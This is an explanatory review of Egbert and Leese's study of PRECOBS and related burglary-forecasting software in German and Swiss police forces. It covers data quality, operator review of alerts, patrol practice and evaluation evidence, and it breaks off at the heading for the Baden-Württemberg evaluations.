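# Criminal Futures: Simon Egbert and Matthias Leese on predictive policing in everyday police work

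## The book, its fieldwork and the software it studied

*Criminal Futures* (2021) is a book about how police in Germany and Switzerland used software to forecast burglaries. Its authors are Simon Egbert, a sociologist at the Technische Universität Berlin, and Matthias Leese, a senior researcher at the Center for Security Studies of ETH Zurich. A "criminal future" is their term for a possible crime that the police turn into a risk estimate and then try to prevent. They wanted to know what has to happen inside a police force before such an estimate changes what a patrol does.

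Egbert had worked on drug testing and lie detection, while Leese studies security technology at places such as airports and borders. Both had recently started looking into predictive policing when they met at a workshop in Freiburg in March 2017 and presented nearly identical research plans. They had begun to interview some of the same officers and software developers, so they merged their projects.

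Egbert and Leese were dissatisfied with the existing literature. In their account, one group of scholars wrote about algorithms and warned of profiling and discrimination, but left out the organisation and routines of the police who were supposed to use them. A more practical group advised forces on how to introduce the software but asked little about its wider effects. Much of the work concerned the United States, so forecasts about individuals received more attention than their actual use would justify.

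### Forecasts about places and about people

Predictive policing uses algorithmic data analysis to estimate where crime may occur, or who may be involved, and to direct police measures accordingly. The term emerged in the United States around 2008 and spread after police in Los Angeles and Santa Cruz adopted a program named PredPol in 2011. Egbert and Leese call it an evolution rather than a revolution. Police had already spent years mapping crime, concentrating patrols on "hot spots" and managing districts by statistics.

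To make a person-based forecast, an analyst may compare someone's characteristics with those of known offenders or look at whom the person knows. The Chicago police took the second approach with their Strategic Subject List, which from 2013 scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. Officers then told people with high scores that the police had noticed them. In Germany, state security units use a similar tool, a questionnaire called RADAR-iTE that covers 73 characteristics, to rank people they already regard as potential Islamist attackers.

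The book studies place-based forecasts, which predict where and when crime is likely. The simplest method predicts that crime will remain concentrated where it was in the past. People disagree about whether to call this "predictive", since local officers usually know these places already. Risk terrain modelling adds data about the surroundings, such as income, building stock and main roads. The police of North Rhine-Westphalia built a system of this kind, SKALA, which estimates risk for neighbourhoods of about 400 households. Most other German and Swiss forces relied on near repeats, which are burglaries that happen close to an earlier one and soon after it.

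The think tank interface says the German systems process only information about places. This is true of the burglary software, but not of all the systems if RADAR-iTE is included.

### How PRECOBS works

The program at the centre of the book is PRECOBS (Pre Crime Observation System). The German company IfmPt developed it in 2011, and during the fieldwork it was the only commercial product of its kind in German. *Predictive Policing* (2019), a project report that Egbert wrote with Susanne Krasmann of the University of Hamburg, gives the fullest account of the program's rules.

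Analysts begin with a simulation on old data. They go through several years of burglary records and pick out the areas where near repeats have occurred significantly often. For Munich and the Nuremberg region, they used records of 45,000 burglaries from six years. In Zurich, they used three years of records to forecast a fourth that had already passed, then compared the result with what had happened.

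From then on, the program automatically monitors only the areas that the simulation has marked. A burglary anywhere else produces no automatic alert, even if it looks professional. The selection of areas can change twice a year, for summer and winter. The marked areas covered about 0.94 percent of the territory in the canton of Aargau and about 10 percent in Basel-Land.

When someone reports a burglary inside a marked area, the program checks it against two lists. Triggers are details that suggest a professional serial offender, such as a quietly drilled window or stolen jewellery. Anti-triggers are details that make such an offender less likely, such as a smashed pane (too noisy) or a missing television (too awkward to carry). According to Egbert and Krasmann, a burglary qualifies if all its features are triggers or neutral.

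A match produces an alert with one of two basic settings, a radius of 500 metres for 168 hours or a radius of 400 metres for 72 hours. The map shows the risk area as coloured squares, with red for a probability above 70 percent. A police employee, called the operator, then accepts or rejects the alert.

All this requires only the time of the burglary, the method of entry, what was stolen, the type of housing, and the address with its coordinates. A pilot in Baden-Württemberg also used weather, infrastructure and social statistics, including the unemployment rate and the share of migrants. In-house systems used much the same idea but calculated the result differently. Berlin's KrimPro replaced the two lists with points, so one amateurish detail did not necessarily decide the result. It subtracted 50 points if the burglar took clothes or food, and added 150 for bank cards and 300 for drilling.

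PRECOBS is based on the theory that professional burglars are rational. They scout a neighbourhood, weigh the likely haul against the risk of arrest and, if the first break-in goes well, strike again nearby before the police can react. The software also draws on routine activity theory, according to which crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone or anything protecting it. These come together at predictable times, such as in autumn and winter, when it gets dark well before people return from work.

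Researchers have confirmed the near-repeat pattern for burglary in several countries. Zurich's police also found it in their own records, where 70 percent of the city's burglaries were followed by another within seven days and 400 metres. But Egbert and Krasmann cite results from the Hamburg police that cast doubt on the pattern there.

It is also unclear why this happens. The "boost" explanation is that the same burglar comes back because the first success taught him something about the area. The "flag" explanation is that the area itself is attractive, perhaps because its houses are badly secured or hard to see into, and different burglars may choose it independently. Egbert and Krasmann think the difference is irrelevant if the police only want to deter, since a patrol is useful either way. That seems right for the patrol but less so for the software, whose triggers and anti-triggers are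 meant to identify a returning professional. If different burglars keep choosing the same badly secured street, it is not obvious why a smashed window should cancel the alert. The police solve few burglaries, so little is known about who commits the repeats, and there is little evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

The program involves little "Big Data" or artificial intelligence. Egbert and Leese say that the model is simple, that the theory determines in advance which pattern the algorithm looks for, and that the main achievement is to automate analysis people used to do by hand. Jens Hälterlein, whom they thank for feedback on their project, made the same point in an interview with the University of Freiburg, calling the method purely statistical. Automation makes forecasts faster, whereas manual ones tended to arrive after the burglar had moved on.

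### Pilots, politics and doubts

Police forces typically ran a simulation, then a pilot of some months, and kept the software if the results looked encouraging. Zurich's municipal police became interested through a 2008 talk by the crime researcher Kate Bowers on mapping likely future burglaries. They did some calculations of their own, agreed on a trial with IfmPt and started the pilot in November 2013. In autumn 2014 they adopted PRECOBS permanently, the first force in the German-speaking countries to do so. Bavaria began its pilot in October 2014 and made the program permanent a year later.

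Egbert and Leese see these pilots as a way of adapting the software and the police force to each other. By labelling the work a research project, a department could change its routines and ask the developers for changes while ordinary policing went on. One officer called this "open-heart surgery". The arrangements were sometimes clumsy. In Zurich and Aargau, PRECOBS ran on a single computer outside the police network, and staff could carry the data across on a USB stick. Zurich kept the computer separate because its IT department would otherwise have had to check every update.

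Some pilots failed, even though failures in a pilot can be treated as learning. Lower Saxony tested an IBM system for several months in 2015, could not show a sufficient effect and turned it down. Basel-Land tried forecasting burglaries of business premises, got no reliable results and became cautious about adding other crimes.

Cost was a concern, particularly for a tool that covered a single offence. The SKALA project in North Rhine-Westphalia cost about €512,000, and Saxony budgeted €101,150 for a PRECOBS pilot in Leipzig. One officer told Egbert and Leese that his department had gone ahead because it expected the system to support other kinds of crime analysis later. Günter Okon, responsible for PRECOBS in Bavaria, defended it as a saving, saying that without the program 25 colleagues across the state's police headquarters would have to do the work.

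Still, Egbert and Krasmann see the spread of the software in Germany as primarily political. Burglary had been rising for years, and the press had noticed. In North Rhine-Westphalia it rose by 18.1 percent in 2015, to 62,362 cases, and the opposition Christian Democrats demanded that the state drop SKALA and buy PRECOBS at once. Shortly before the 2017 election, the interior minister, Ralf Jäger, held a press conference where he credited police measures, including SKALA, with a recent fall in burglaries and announced that he wanted the system across the state. In Bavaria, his counterpart Joachim Herrmann said he was optimistic about PRECOBS before the internal feasibility study was finished. Germany had more burglaries in the 1990s but no comparable official reaction, which supports the political explanation, although no such software was available then.

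Officers were harder to persuade than ministers. A senior officer said that colleagues with twenty years of working routines respond to any reform with, "But we have always done it like this and it has worked." Another worried about automation and police robots. Many in the police were also disappointed, because they had hoped to catch professional burglars in the act and this had not happened by the time of Egbert and Krasmann's report. These reactions are consistent with earlier research by the criminologist Janet Chan and her colleagues, who found in 2001 that police often adapt a new technology to their existing habits instead of changing those habits.

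### The fieldwork

The research ran from 2016 to 2019 and covered 11 police departments. Seven were German state forces: Bavaria, Berlin, Baden-Württemberg, Hamburg, Lower Saxony, North Rhine-Westphalia and Brandenburg. The other four were Swiss: the cantonal police of Aargau, Basel-Land and Zurich, and the municipal police of Zurich.

Egbert and Leese conducted 62 interviews, mostly with police officers, from crime analysts and planners to shift supervisors and patrol officers. They also interviewed the people who designed and programmed the software. They sat beside analysts at work, attended a users' meeting that IfmPt organised in 2018 and held a workshop for Swiss forces, recording their observations in 40 field protocols. They also collected 378 documents, including manuals, evaluations and parliamentary debates. They coded everything by theme, starting with broad categories such as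 "data" and "space" and adding others based on what they found in the material.

Egbert and Leese do not treat the study as a formal comparison, because the departments differed in resources, politics, strategy and software all at once. They also don't expect the findings to generalise easily, since police organisation varies so much from place to place, though they report that the findings closely match earlier studies of technology in policing. They chose the two countries partly because they worked there and spoke the language.

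The study also offers little on forces that considered forecasting software and decided against it, because every department in it was using, testing or developing such software. Egbert and Leese promised their sources anonymity, including the names of their institutions. That probably made the interviews franker, but readers can't tell whether two sceptical officers worked in the same force or different ones.

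The book also most likely names the wrong German state in its list of PRECOBS users. Egbert and Leese count six among their 11 departments, namely Bavaria, Lower Saxony and the four Swiss forces. But Egbert and Krasmann report that Lower Saxony rejected the IBM system and built its own program, PreMAP, and that Baden-Württemberg piloted PRECOBS. *Predictive Policing in Deutschland*, a Bundestag paper from the liberal FDP group, assigns the systems the same way. Gerstner evaluated the phase of Baden-Württemberg's pilot that began in October 2015 in *Using Predictive Policing to Prevent Residential Burglary*, and Gerstner and Dohse (2022) covered a second phase, in 2017 and 2018, in *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*. Replacing Lower Saxony with Baden-Württemberg would leave the total at six.

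### How an algorithm moves people

Knowing how a program as simple as PRECOBS works explains little about its effects, because two police forces can run the same calculation and use the result quite differently. Egbert and Leese therefore borrow from Science and Technology Studies, a field that examines technology together with its social setting. They treat predictive policing as a sociotechnical system made up of the software and the people, rules, routines and equipment that make it work. This includes morning briefings, patrol cars, data protection law, election campaigns and gut feelings.

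Egbert and Leese's main tool is the concept of translation, which they take from the French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour. Translation means turning one group's knowledge into something the next group will understand and act on. Latour argued that each person who receives an order or a claim in an organisation can pass it on, alter it or drop it. In a police force, orders and claims travel as reporting forms, screens, emails and maps, and somebody at every desk has to find them worth acting on. Egbert and Leese therefore ask of their material, "How does an algorithm move people?"

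They divide the answer into a chain of four steps:

1. Officers turn a crime into data.
2. Software and analysts turn the data into an estimate of risk.
3. Staff put the estimate on a map and send it through the force.
4. Patrols act on it in the street.

Patrols may then change where and when burglars strike, which changes the next round of data and makes the process a loop. Researchers at the RAND Corporation drew a similar cycle in 2013. Egbert and Leese add attention to the gaps between the steps, where people with different jobs and priorities have to be coordinated.

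Egbert and Krasmann argue that accuracy matters but is not enough, contrary to the common view in marketing and politics that better prediction simply means better policing. Even the most precise forecast prevents nothing if no patrol acts on it, and the best algorithm cannot produce a valid forecast from poor data. One could object that this argument is too easy, since any instruction in a large organisation has to pass through people. Its worth depends on whether the fieldwork can show where forecasts stalled and why, beginning with the officer who writes up the burglary.

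## From a reported burglary to an approved alert

PRECOBS uses only a few facts about each burglary. Supporters of the method count this as an advantage, because the police record those facts anyway. But Egbert and Leese found that several of these facts were uncertain when the software needed them.

### Turning a burglary into data

Burglars prefer empty homes, so residents usually discover a break-in only when they return, which may be the same evening or, after a holiday, a week later. Some then wait before they call the police. One interviewee described victims who reported a burglary after five days although they knew roughly when it had happened. The program counted the burglary as new and produced an alert that came too late to be useful. The interviewees disagreed on why people wait. They were more confident about the total number of burglaries, because most victims are insured and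 need a police report to make a claim.

The method of entry can be just as unclear. A window may already have been cracked before the burglary, and tool marks don't always show whether the burglar levered it open or drilled it. Victims also need time to work out what is missing. PRECOBS uses these details to distinguish professionals from amateurs, so a mistake can trigger an alert or prevent one.

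Officers then have to assign the case a numerical code, called a key, from a list the police originally devised for crime statistics. One analyst said that some 50 keys related to residential burglary. An officer who can't remember 436000 may enter 400000, which means grand larceny. The analyst then has to work out from the free text whether somebody kicked in the door or, for example, a brother emptied a piggy bank. The number of keys is uncertain, because another published translation of this interview instead mentions 50 cases under burglary-like keys, of which perhaps 17 were burglaries. In both versions, the analyst could not rely on the recorded category.

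Much of this work happens at night. An analyst who used to patrol recalled returning to the station at three or half past three in the morning, with the shift ending at four, and entering only the most important points. Many officers entered the code for levering as the method of entry, because it is the most common method and they know the number by heart. Several departments redesigned their electronic forms so that officers could not submit a report with a mandatory field empty, but officers in a hurry picked whatever was at the top of the drop-down menu. These mistakes are harder to notice than a blank because the record looks complete. Both habits also make burglaries look more alike than they are, which is a problem for a program that relies on differences in method.

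Egbert and Leese attribute this more to the division of labour than to carelessness. A patrol officer wants to finish the case, while an analyst wants good data, and the officer gains nothing from the extra effort of providing it. Before introducing PRECOBS, one force of about 1,600 officers tried to change this by holding an information event, sending out its reporting manual and reminding officers to complete reports within 24 hours. Most forces also had several people check each report, from the officer's supervisor to a central database unit. Still, an analyst complained that a file might give the time of a burglary as "weekend" long after investigators had worked it out more precisely.

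### Fast records and reliable ones

Every department in the study had at least two kinds of database. Police open an entry in the process management database when somebody contacts them, mainly to track who is responsible for what. Information reaches this database quickly, but much of it is provisional. The case file database holds what investigators have verified, including the time, the place and the stolen goods, but a burglary may take days to appear there in a usable form.

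The departments chose the faster, unverified records. Near-repeat theory assumes that the risk of another burglary falls rapidly after the first 72 hours, so waiting for verified files would have produced alerts for series that were already over. The departments knew this choice made their data less reliable. One analyst described working with "completely invalidated data" half an hour after officers had entered it, and then trying to check as much as possible as quickly as possible. Another recalled a burglary that was reclassified as property damage three days later. Patrols could have spent three evenings looking for a burglar before that correction arrived.

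The choice makes sense if the theory is right, since even a perfect record is useless to a patrol once the burglar has moved on. It is less clear how much accuracy the departments lost. Egbert and Leese say the departments experimented until the fast data seemed "good enough", but report no comparison of forecasts from the two databases. A force could compare them by running the program twice on the same past weeks, once with the records as officers first entered them and once with the corrected records. This would also help check the simulations that forces ran before their pilots. Those simulations used old records, which the police had presumably had time to correct, so they may have made the program look more accurate than it was in daily use.

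### Once a day

Leese's chapter *"We Do That Once Per Day"* (2020) draws on 23 interviews and on observations in four German and Swiss police departments that all used PRECOBS. In most of these departments, the operator loaded the new burglaries onto a stand-alone computer each morning, ran the analysis, checked any alerts and wrote a short summary of each one for the planners. The computer then went back into storage until the next day. Software companies advertised a much faster process. PredPol's website promised analysis "as new crimes come in", and a developer told Leese that a fully automated system would be no problem technically.

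In the following example timetable, the times on Monday and the start of dusk on Tuesday are invented. The office hours and processing times come from *Criminal Futures*.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 17:00 | A burglar breaks into an empty house in the winter dusk. |
| Monday, 18:30 | The residents come home and call the police. A patrol records the burglary on a tablet. |
| Tuesday, 07:00 | The day shift arrives and starts checking the records, which the evening supervisor was too busy to do. |
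| Tuesday, 09:30 | The checks are finished. |
| Tuesday, 10:00 to 11:00 | The operator starts the analysis. |
| 15 to 30 minutes later | The alert is ready for distribution. |
| Tuesday, 16:00 | Patrols go to the risk area as the next dusk begins. |

Egbert and Leese put the winter dusk window at three to four hours. If a professional burglar works only in that window, the police have about 20 hours to prepare for the next one, so an alert at 3 a.m. would be no more useful than one at 11 a.m.

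Leese adds that the police were content with one analysis a day because they could not have reacted to more. If an analyst reports one alert at nine and another at eleven, the planners must redo the schedule or ignore the second. He calls this "institutional ponderousness". Faster software is pointless if the main reason is that burglars work in daily cycles, but it might benefit a force with more officers if the main reason is that the police are slow to reschedule.

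For burglary, the evidence favours the daily cycle. One department ran the analysis twice a day so that the early evening shift would have fresh results. Another added an evening run but found it of little use because there were rarely new burglaries to process at night. In Baden-Württemberg's first pilot, the police imported data three times a day through a direct link. The evaluation found a median of 20 hours between a burglary and its alert, but only two hours between data import and alert, so most of the delay came before the software had anything to analyse. When another burglary followed, it came a median of 50 hours after the first, so the typical alert was early enough. The evaluation found no link between slower alerts and more repeat burglaries, though this may be because most alerts went out fairly quickly.

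Despite the averages, 39 percent of alerts in the same pilot went out more than 24 hours after the burglary and so missed the next daily cycle. More frequent analysis would not help much when a family discovers the burglary only after a week's holiday.

An officer compared the result to a weather forecast, which people check in the morning and don't want updated all day. The comparison fits the patrols, who need a plan for their shift. It fits the analysts less well because an alert, unlike a day's weather forecast, usually still applies the next day.

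### When alerts pile up

Suppose the alert in the example runs for seven days, from Tuesday to the following Monday. On Thursday, another burglary elsewhere in the city produces a second seven-day alert. Both are then active for five days, from Thursday to Monday. With one new alert every day, a department would soon have seven active at any time.

The police can reduce the patrol work by limiting the hours each alert covers. One department marked its alerts with the Italian words for day, evening and night, and patrols had to cover an evening alert only around dusk. At three to four hours a day, that is 21 to 28 hours over the week instead of 168. Limiting the hours does not reduce the number of places that need a patrol at the same time, and in winter the alerts for dusk burglaries all cover the same few hours.

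An analyst in one department once had 20 active alerts, or almost three new ones a day if each lasted a week. The department could not act on all of them, and the analyst had no criteria for deciding which mattered most. The choice of, say, number eight or number ten was therefore more or less random, and the rest were postponed.

Others dealt with the problem earlier by changing the program's settings. When too many alerts came in, one operator tightened the criteria to get "fewer alerts with better quality", and loosened them again when little was happening. Egbert and Leese found that only experienced, senior analysts dared to do this, since they might have to answer for a burglary in an area where they had effectively switched off alerts.

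Egbert and Leese call the practice idiosyncratic and subjective, but it is more defensible than choosing areas at random. If a force can patrol only five areas, it should want the five with the highest risk, and a stricter threshold is a reasonable way to find them. But the number of alerts then depends partly on how many officers are available, so a fall in alerts does not necessarily mean a fall in risk. Comparisons between two forces, or between two months in the same force, mean little without a record of the settings.

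### What the operator is for

In all the departments, the program stopped at each alert and waited for a person to approve it. Automation researchers call this a human "in the loop", as opposed to "on the loop", where the person supervises a process that continues unless someone intervenes. The departments could have automated more of the process but chose not to.

Some reasons were general. One interviewee said, "I would never trust a machine 100%", and police forces must be able to justify where they send patrols. But the main reason was data quality. The operator was supposed to catch mistakes that the police themselves had made a few hours earlier, which is why Egbert and Leese call the problem "homemade".

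PRECOBS marks missing values in yellow, triggers in blue and anti-triggers in magenta, so the operator can quickly see what supports an alert and where to investigate further. The operator can then read the free text, consult other files or ask colleagues. Departments usually had three to six operators, most of whom came from the existing police staff and took a two-day course from IfmPt.

The operators say they add the story behind the burglary. If the only thing missing is a PlayStation, the culprit may well be an acquaintance or someone who needs money for drugs, so a professional is unlikely to return to the street. Someone who broke into a flat that had been vacant for a month may have needed a place to sleep. In another case, a former partner had come back for the television after a break-up. Bicycles stolen from a basement were another reason to reject an alert, although the basement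 technically belongs to the flat.

These are good reasons, but some of them don't require much human insight. A missing television is already an anti-trigger under the rules that Egbert and Krasmann describe, so the program should have excluded that burglary unless the theft wasn't recorded or the local list was different. A form could also have a separate entry for basements. In such cases the operator is making up for poor data or a crude list, and a better program could do part of the work. But someone has to talk to the people involved to learn about the break-up.

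### Saying no to the program

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even against one's own judgement. Senior officers knew about this danger and told operators that they were free to reject alerts. According to the interviews, some departments accepted about 50 percent of alerts and others up to 80 percent. In Baden-Württemberg's first pilot, police accepted 183 of 206 predictions, or 89 percent. That total seems to include alerts that operators created themselves, so the acceptance rate for automatic ones may have been lower.

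A department that rejects half its alerts does not necessarily have stronger human control than one that rejects a fifth. An operator may reject a sound alert because no patrol is free, and one who has already tightened the settings will probably have fewer bad alerts to reject. Comparing how many burglaries followed accepted and rejected alerts would be a better test of the operators' judgement, but Egbert and Leese do not do this.

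Egbert and Leese found that less senior operators were reluctant to reject alerts. Several hinted that it was safer to accept a doubtful alert than to explain a wrong rejection afterwards. The official documentation also advised operators to reject an alert only if they had information that clearly contradicted it, such as an arrest that nobody had entered in the database yet. Some departments expected operators to give reasons for a rejection.

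The operators' fear of blame was rational. If they reject an alert and a burglary follows, everyone can see the mistake, but if they accept a needless alert and nothing happens, the patrols seem to have deterred the burglar. Reassurance from a superior doesn't change this asymmetry, which also makes it hard for operators to learn which alerts they were wrong to accept.

Many operators found it hard to give the kind of reasons the procedure required, and cited a "gut feeling" or experience. One operator knew a wealthy neighbourhood of old houses where nothing had happened all summer. After two or three burglaries in a row there, the operator expected more within two to five days, whether or not the program classified them as near repeats. This reasoning is close to the near-repeat theory, but it uses local knowledge instead of the trigger lists.

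Egbert and Leese think such feelings may sometimes be more accurate than the software, given the state of the data, but that they put an operator at a disadvantage when disputing a calculated result. The claim about accuracy is plausible but untested. The operator who said gut feeling was usually not far off was judging their own record. Operators could also draw different conclusions from similar facts. One would not pass on an alert if a witness had described the burglar, because a burglar who has been seen is unlikely to come back. Another agreed that a sighting lowers the risk, but still used the alert if there was a known series of burglaries in the area.

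Departments tried to strengthen the operator's position. One introduced a four-eyes rule, which required the operator to discuss every alert with a colleague and explain the reasons for approving or rejecting it. In another, the team discussed the alerts every morning. A third gave its operators a checklist of questions, including whether the burglar had entered the living area or only a basement or garage, how recent the burglary was, whether it could have been an inside job, and whether anyone had seen or already arrested the offender.

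The four-eyes rule is probably the most useful of these measures, because it removes the advantage of simply accepting an alert. A checklist helps an operator turn a vague doubt into a reason others can examine, but it can do little for an analyst who relies on intuitive knowledge of the neighbourhood. Egbert and Leese do not report whether either measure changed the acceptance rate.

### How much control this gives

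Operators could stop an alert, and in some departments they did so about half the time. In the Baden-Württemberg pilot, they could also create an alert by hand from any burglary the program listed in a 500-metre fringe around the monitored areas. In Stuttgart, they created more alerts this way than the program produced automatically.

Egbert and Leese nevertheless write of the "relative helplessness" of people who work with complex and possibly opaque security software. This description fits PRECOBS poorly, since by their own account its algorithm is simple and fixed, and the six operators interviewed for the Baden-Württemberg evaluation said they could usually understand why an alert had appeared. Those six were experienced burglary analysts, which may explain some of their confidence. Junior operators seem to have hesitated mostly because of concern about who would be blamed, and a more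 transparent program would not remove that concern.

Operators had less control over what the program missed. They can catch a false alarm by reviewing alerts, but a burglary filed under the wrong key may never produce an alert. An operator can find it only by going through the other records, as the analyst with the piggy bank did, and automation was supposed to save that work.

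## From an alert to a patrol, and the evidence on burglary

After approving an alert, the operator writes a one-page memo and emails it to the force's central planning and operations unit. Planners check how many officers are available and decide whether and how to act. They send the memo on to the local stations, where a supervisor presents it to the patrols at the briefing before their shift. Egbert and Leese found that the procedure varied somewhat between departments. In one, the chief added an assessment and either recommended measures or left the decision to the stations. In another, every station in the city received a morning email listing the new burglaries, the new alerts and the station responsible for each.

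### The memo and the map

Most of the memo is a map. A dot in the middle marks the burglary that triggered the alert, and a circle around it shows the alert's radius. Neighbourhoods are not circular, so the operator can also outline a risk area by hand along main roads or railway lines. The program can add its 250-by-250-metre squares, coloured from green to red according to how many burglaries the police have recorded in each.

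Some departments removed the coloured tiles because patrols went almost exclusively to the red ones. This was probably wise, because the colours depend on old burglaries. An officer who follows them is patrolling a traditional hot spot, the approach that near-repeat software was supposed to improve on. Operators also had to avoid ridicule. Patrols joked that they now had to police fish when one map included a river and a sluice gate.

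The facts about the burglary that the program used appear below the map. Some memos also recommend measures, such as vehicle checks or uniformed patrols. One analyst reminded planners that dusk alerts required no patrols on Sundays, when people are at home in the evening.

Most departments simplified the memo again for the patrols. The handout was little more than a larger map, with the dates of the alert, a few facts about the burglary and the preferred type of patrol. Officers liked this. One said he would enter the area by a particular street, work through to the other side and treat the railway line as the border, without worrying about the exact position of the circle.

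### What each redrawing leaves out

Egbert and Leese interpret these simplifications through Latour's argument that scientific claims become harder to dispute each time somebody turns them into a simpler table, graph or image. The operator can still see that a method of entry is doubtful, but the planner sees a memo with a recommendation, and the patrol officer sees a map. Egbert and Leese argue that by then, a statement that burglary might be more likely has become "there will be crime here".

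Egbert and Leese are right that the memo leaves out the quality of the data and the operator's confidence in the forecast. This matters most to a supervisor with two alerts and one free patrol car, who cannot tell that the operator accepted one alert only as a precaution.

The psychological claim is less convincing. A patrol officer told Egbert and Leese that "in this area something could happen", which is an accurate reading of a risk estimate. A senior officer said colleagues wanted to know why they should go to an area and had "no blind faith in technology". If the maps had become indisputable, departments would not have had to work so hard to persuade people to follow them.

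### Notices to the public

The cantonal police of Aargau also published burglary warnings. Their app had a page of general advice and a news section, where one notice reported an increase in burglaries in a particular area over the previous 14 days. On Facebook, they posted a map of the small town of Muri with a large red dot and the words "Beware of burglars!" The linked page warned that houses and ground-floor flats were likely targets.

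Almost all the departments decided not to tell residents when they lived in a current risk area. They worried about frightening people, lowering property values, raising insurance premiums and informing burglars. Where police did publish alerts, some municipalities complained that this would scare off taxpayers. The police then began choosing which alerts to publish so that no area appeared too often, but this annoyed municipalities with few burglaries. It also made the alerts less useful, since residents could no longer assume that the areas listed had the highest risk.

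### Where alerts got lost

Police officers did not always read the alerts. Several departments put their memos on the intranet, but patrol officers admitted that they rarely looked there. Officers on a mailing list overlooked the memos among their other emails. One analyst, who described himself as "the guilty conscience", phoned colleagues to ask whether they had seen the latest alert, and sometimes they hadn't. Briefings were more reliable because a supervisor handed out the map and explained it.

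Patrols also had to find time for risk areas between emergency calls. They couldn't make a detour through one on the way to a robbery or a serious accident, and on a busy shift they might not get there at all. One officer said that in case of doubt, "PRECOBS has a lower priority."

Vendors and politicians had suggested that forecasting would let the police do more with less. Egbert and Leese conclude that it may require extra staff. That makes it harder to judge the software, because additional patrols might reduce burglary even if the police chose the areas without it.

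### Persuading officers nobody can follow

Since police forces introduced cars and two-way radios in the 1960s, patrol officers have had considerable freedom to decide where to go between calls. Researchers in the 1970s found that random patrols did little to prevent crime, which gave managers a reason to restrict this freedom. Officers value the freedom because they believe they know from experience where trouble is likely. Criminologists describe this as a conflict between craft and science.

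German and Swiss supervisors had limited means of enforcing patrol orders. Unions called GPS tracking of patrols "spying", and data protection law also restricted it. One interviewee complained about colleagues who put the handout in their back pocket and forgot about it. A shift supervisor objected that an order to patrol an area was still an order, but he could not easily check whether officers had obeyed it.

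Departments therefore held information events and ran internal campaigns to explain the method and persuade officers to accept work that many found boring. Interviewees compared police work to hunting, whereas a successful preventive patrol ends with nothing to report. One senior officer contrasted officers who spent three quiet hours in a residential area with colleagues who spent the same time on traffic checks and had three confiscated driving licences as proof of their work. If burglary did fall, the software might get the credit instead of the officers on patrol.

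A police force that promotes officers for making arrests should expect them to look for arrests, whether or not it uses algorithms, so a better map would not solve this problem.

### What officers did in risk areas

Almost all the patrol officers in the study said they tried to visit risk areas when they could. Most described this as ordinary patrolling with a little more attention. They drove more slowly, opened the car window, turned down the radio or got out and walked for 15 minutes. Some talked to residents about locking their doors, and in one department they could leave a postcard if they saw a window ajar. They also looked for people who seemed out of place, which raises the problem of profiling.

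One officer liked to park in the shadows and observe. This might help catch a burglar, but it does not deter one who never notices the car. Another officer deliberately drove through the small side streets so that burglars would see the police.

Officers asked whether they follow a superior's order have an obvious reason to say yes. Egbert and Leese write that there was virtually no way to check, but Gerstner had checked in Baden-Württemberg using anonymised GPS data from police vehicles. In the first pilot, police presence around the burglary was on average 73 percent higher during an alert than at other times, and it rose in 94 percent of cases. In the second pilot, Gerstner and Dohse found that patrols spent about 100 to 125 percent more time in the areas with alerts. Presence also rose after burglaries for which the stations received no alert, but only by roughly 30 to 75 percent.

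So the alerts did affect patrols there, adding to something officers were already doing. This fits a senior officer's suspicion that patrols react intuitively to a burglary once they hear about it at the briefing.

### Riding along in Philadelphia

For a closer view of patrol officers, there is an American study based on observation. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher (2019), in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, report on a randomised experiment that ran in Philadelphia from June 2015 to January 2016. It had one three-month phase for property crime and another for violent crime. In each phase, the researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five:

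- Control districts patrolled as usual.
- In awareness districts, officers heard about the predicted areas at roll call and went there when they could.
- Marked-car districts also assigned a marked police car to those areas.
- Unmarked-car districts assigned an unmarked car instead.

A program called HunchLab selected three squares, each 500 feet (about 150 metres) wide, in each district for each shift. Eight researchers accompanied the assigned cars on just over 100 eight-hour shifts and took notes on what officers did and said.

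Many officers thought that predicting crime with a computer was impossible in principle. Others complained about particular mistakes, for example that the program did not move a square after a homicide one block outside it. Some wanted the researchers to ask street officers where the squares should go. Yet officers accepted the department's ordinary crime maps, which used the same data. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that officers can interpret a map of past crimes for themselves, while a prediction replaces their interpretation.

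The experiment also tried to protect the time of overworked patrols by excusing the assigned cars from most calls elsewhere. Officers hated this because they felt they were leaving their own share of the work to colleagues, or even leaving them in danger. The department had received no additional staff, so each assigned car meant one fewer to respond to emergencies.

Some officers saw benefits. One discovered streets she had never patrolled despite years in the district. Others had time to talk to residents and gather information. The squares were so small that a predicted crime almost never happened while officers were there. Ratcliffe and colleagues wonder whether larger areas would cause less frustration. A German risk area with a radius of 500 metres is more than 30 times as large as one of the squares, but officers there also complained about the workload.

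Gerstner's online survey after the first Baden-Württemberg pilot is consistent with this. About 730 officers took part, though they were not a representative sample. In Stuttgart, where the police put more effort into alerts, 41 percent wanted to continue with PRECOBS, compared with 62 percent in Karlsruhe. Officers who dealt with many alerts were more likely to oppose it.

### Burglary fell, with and without the software

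Departments in the study reported that burglary fell by 10, 30 or even 40 percent after the pilots began, and some considered this enough. One senior officer said, "What exactly caused it did not even matter."

According to the police statistics that Gerstner and Dohse cite, burglaries in Germany fell by 30 percent between 2015 and 2017, from 167,136 to 116,540. Burglary fell in every German state and in several other European countries. Forces had often bought the software when burglary was near its peak, so some decline was likely even without it.

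Individual alerts are also hard to interpret. If no burglary follows, the patrol may have deterred the burglar, the burglar may have been ill, or the forecast may have been wrong. Even an arrest may not show that the software helped. One officer described a case in which a neighbour hears a noise and calls the police during an alert. Without the software, the patrol might have arrived 30 seconds later, but it would still have come.

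The same interviewee recalled that in autumn 2015, when the arrival of refugees tied up the officers who normally covered the alerts, all the predicted repeat burglaries "actually happened". Egbert and Leese call this anecdotal at best. Later figures from Baden-Württemberg also cast doubt on it, since about four in five alerts there were not followed by a repeat burglary, even when nobody passed them on.

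Egbert and Leese consider it almost impossible to establish the software's effect, partly because neighbourhoods differ and partly because withholding protection from some would be unfair. American researchers had already run trials, with conflicting results. Mohler and colleagues reported in 2015 that patrols based on algorithmic forecasts reduced crime, while in 2014 Hunt and colleagues had found no evidence of a reduction in Shreveport, Louisiana.

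### The two evaluations in Baden-Württemberg

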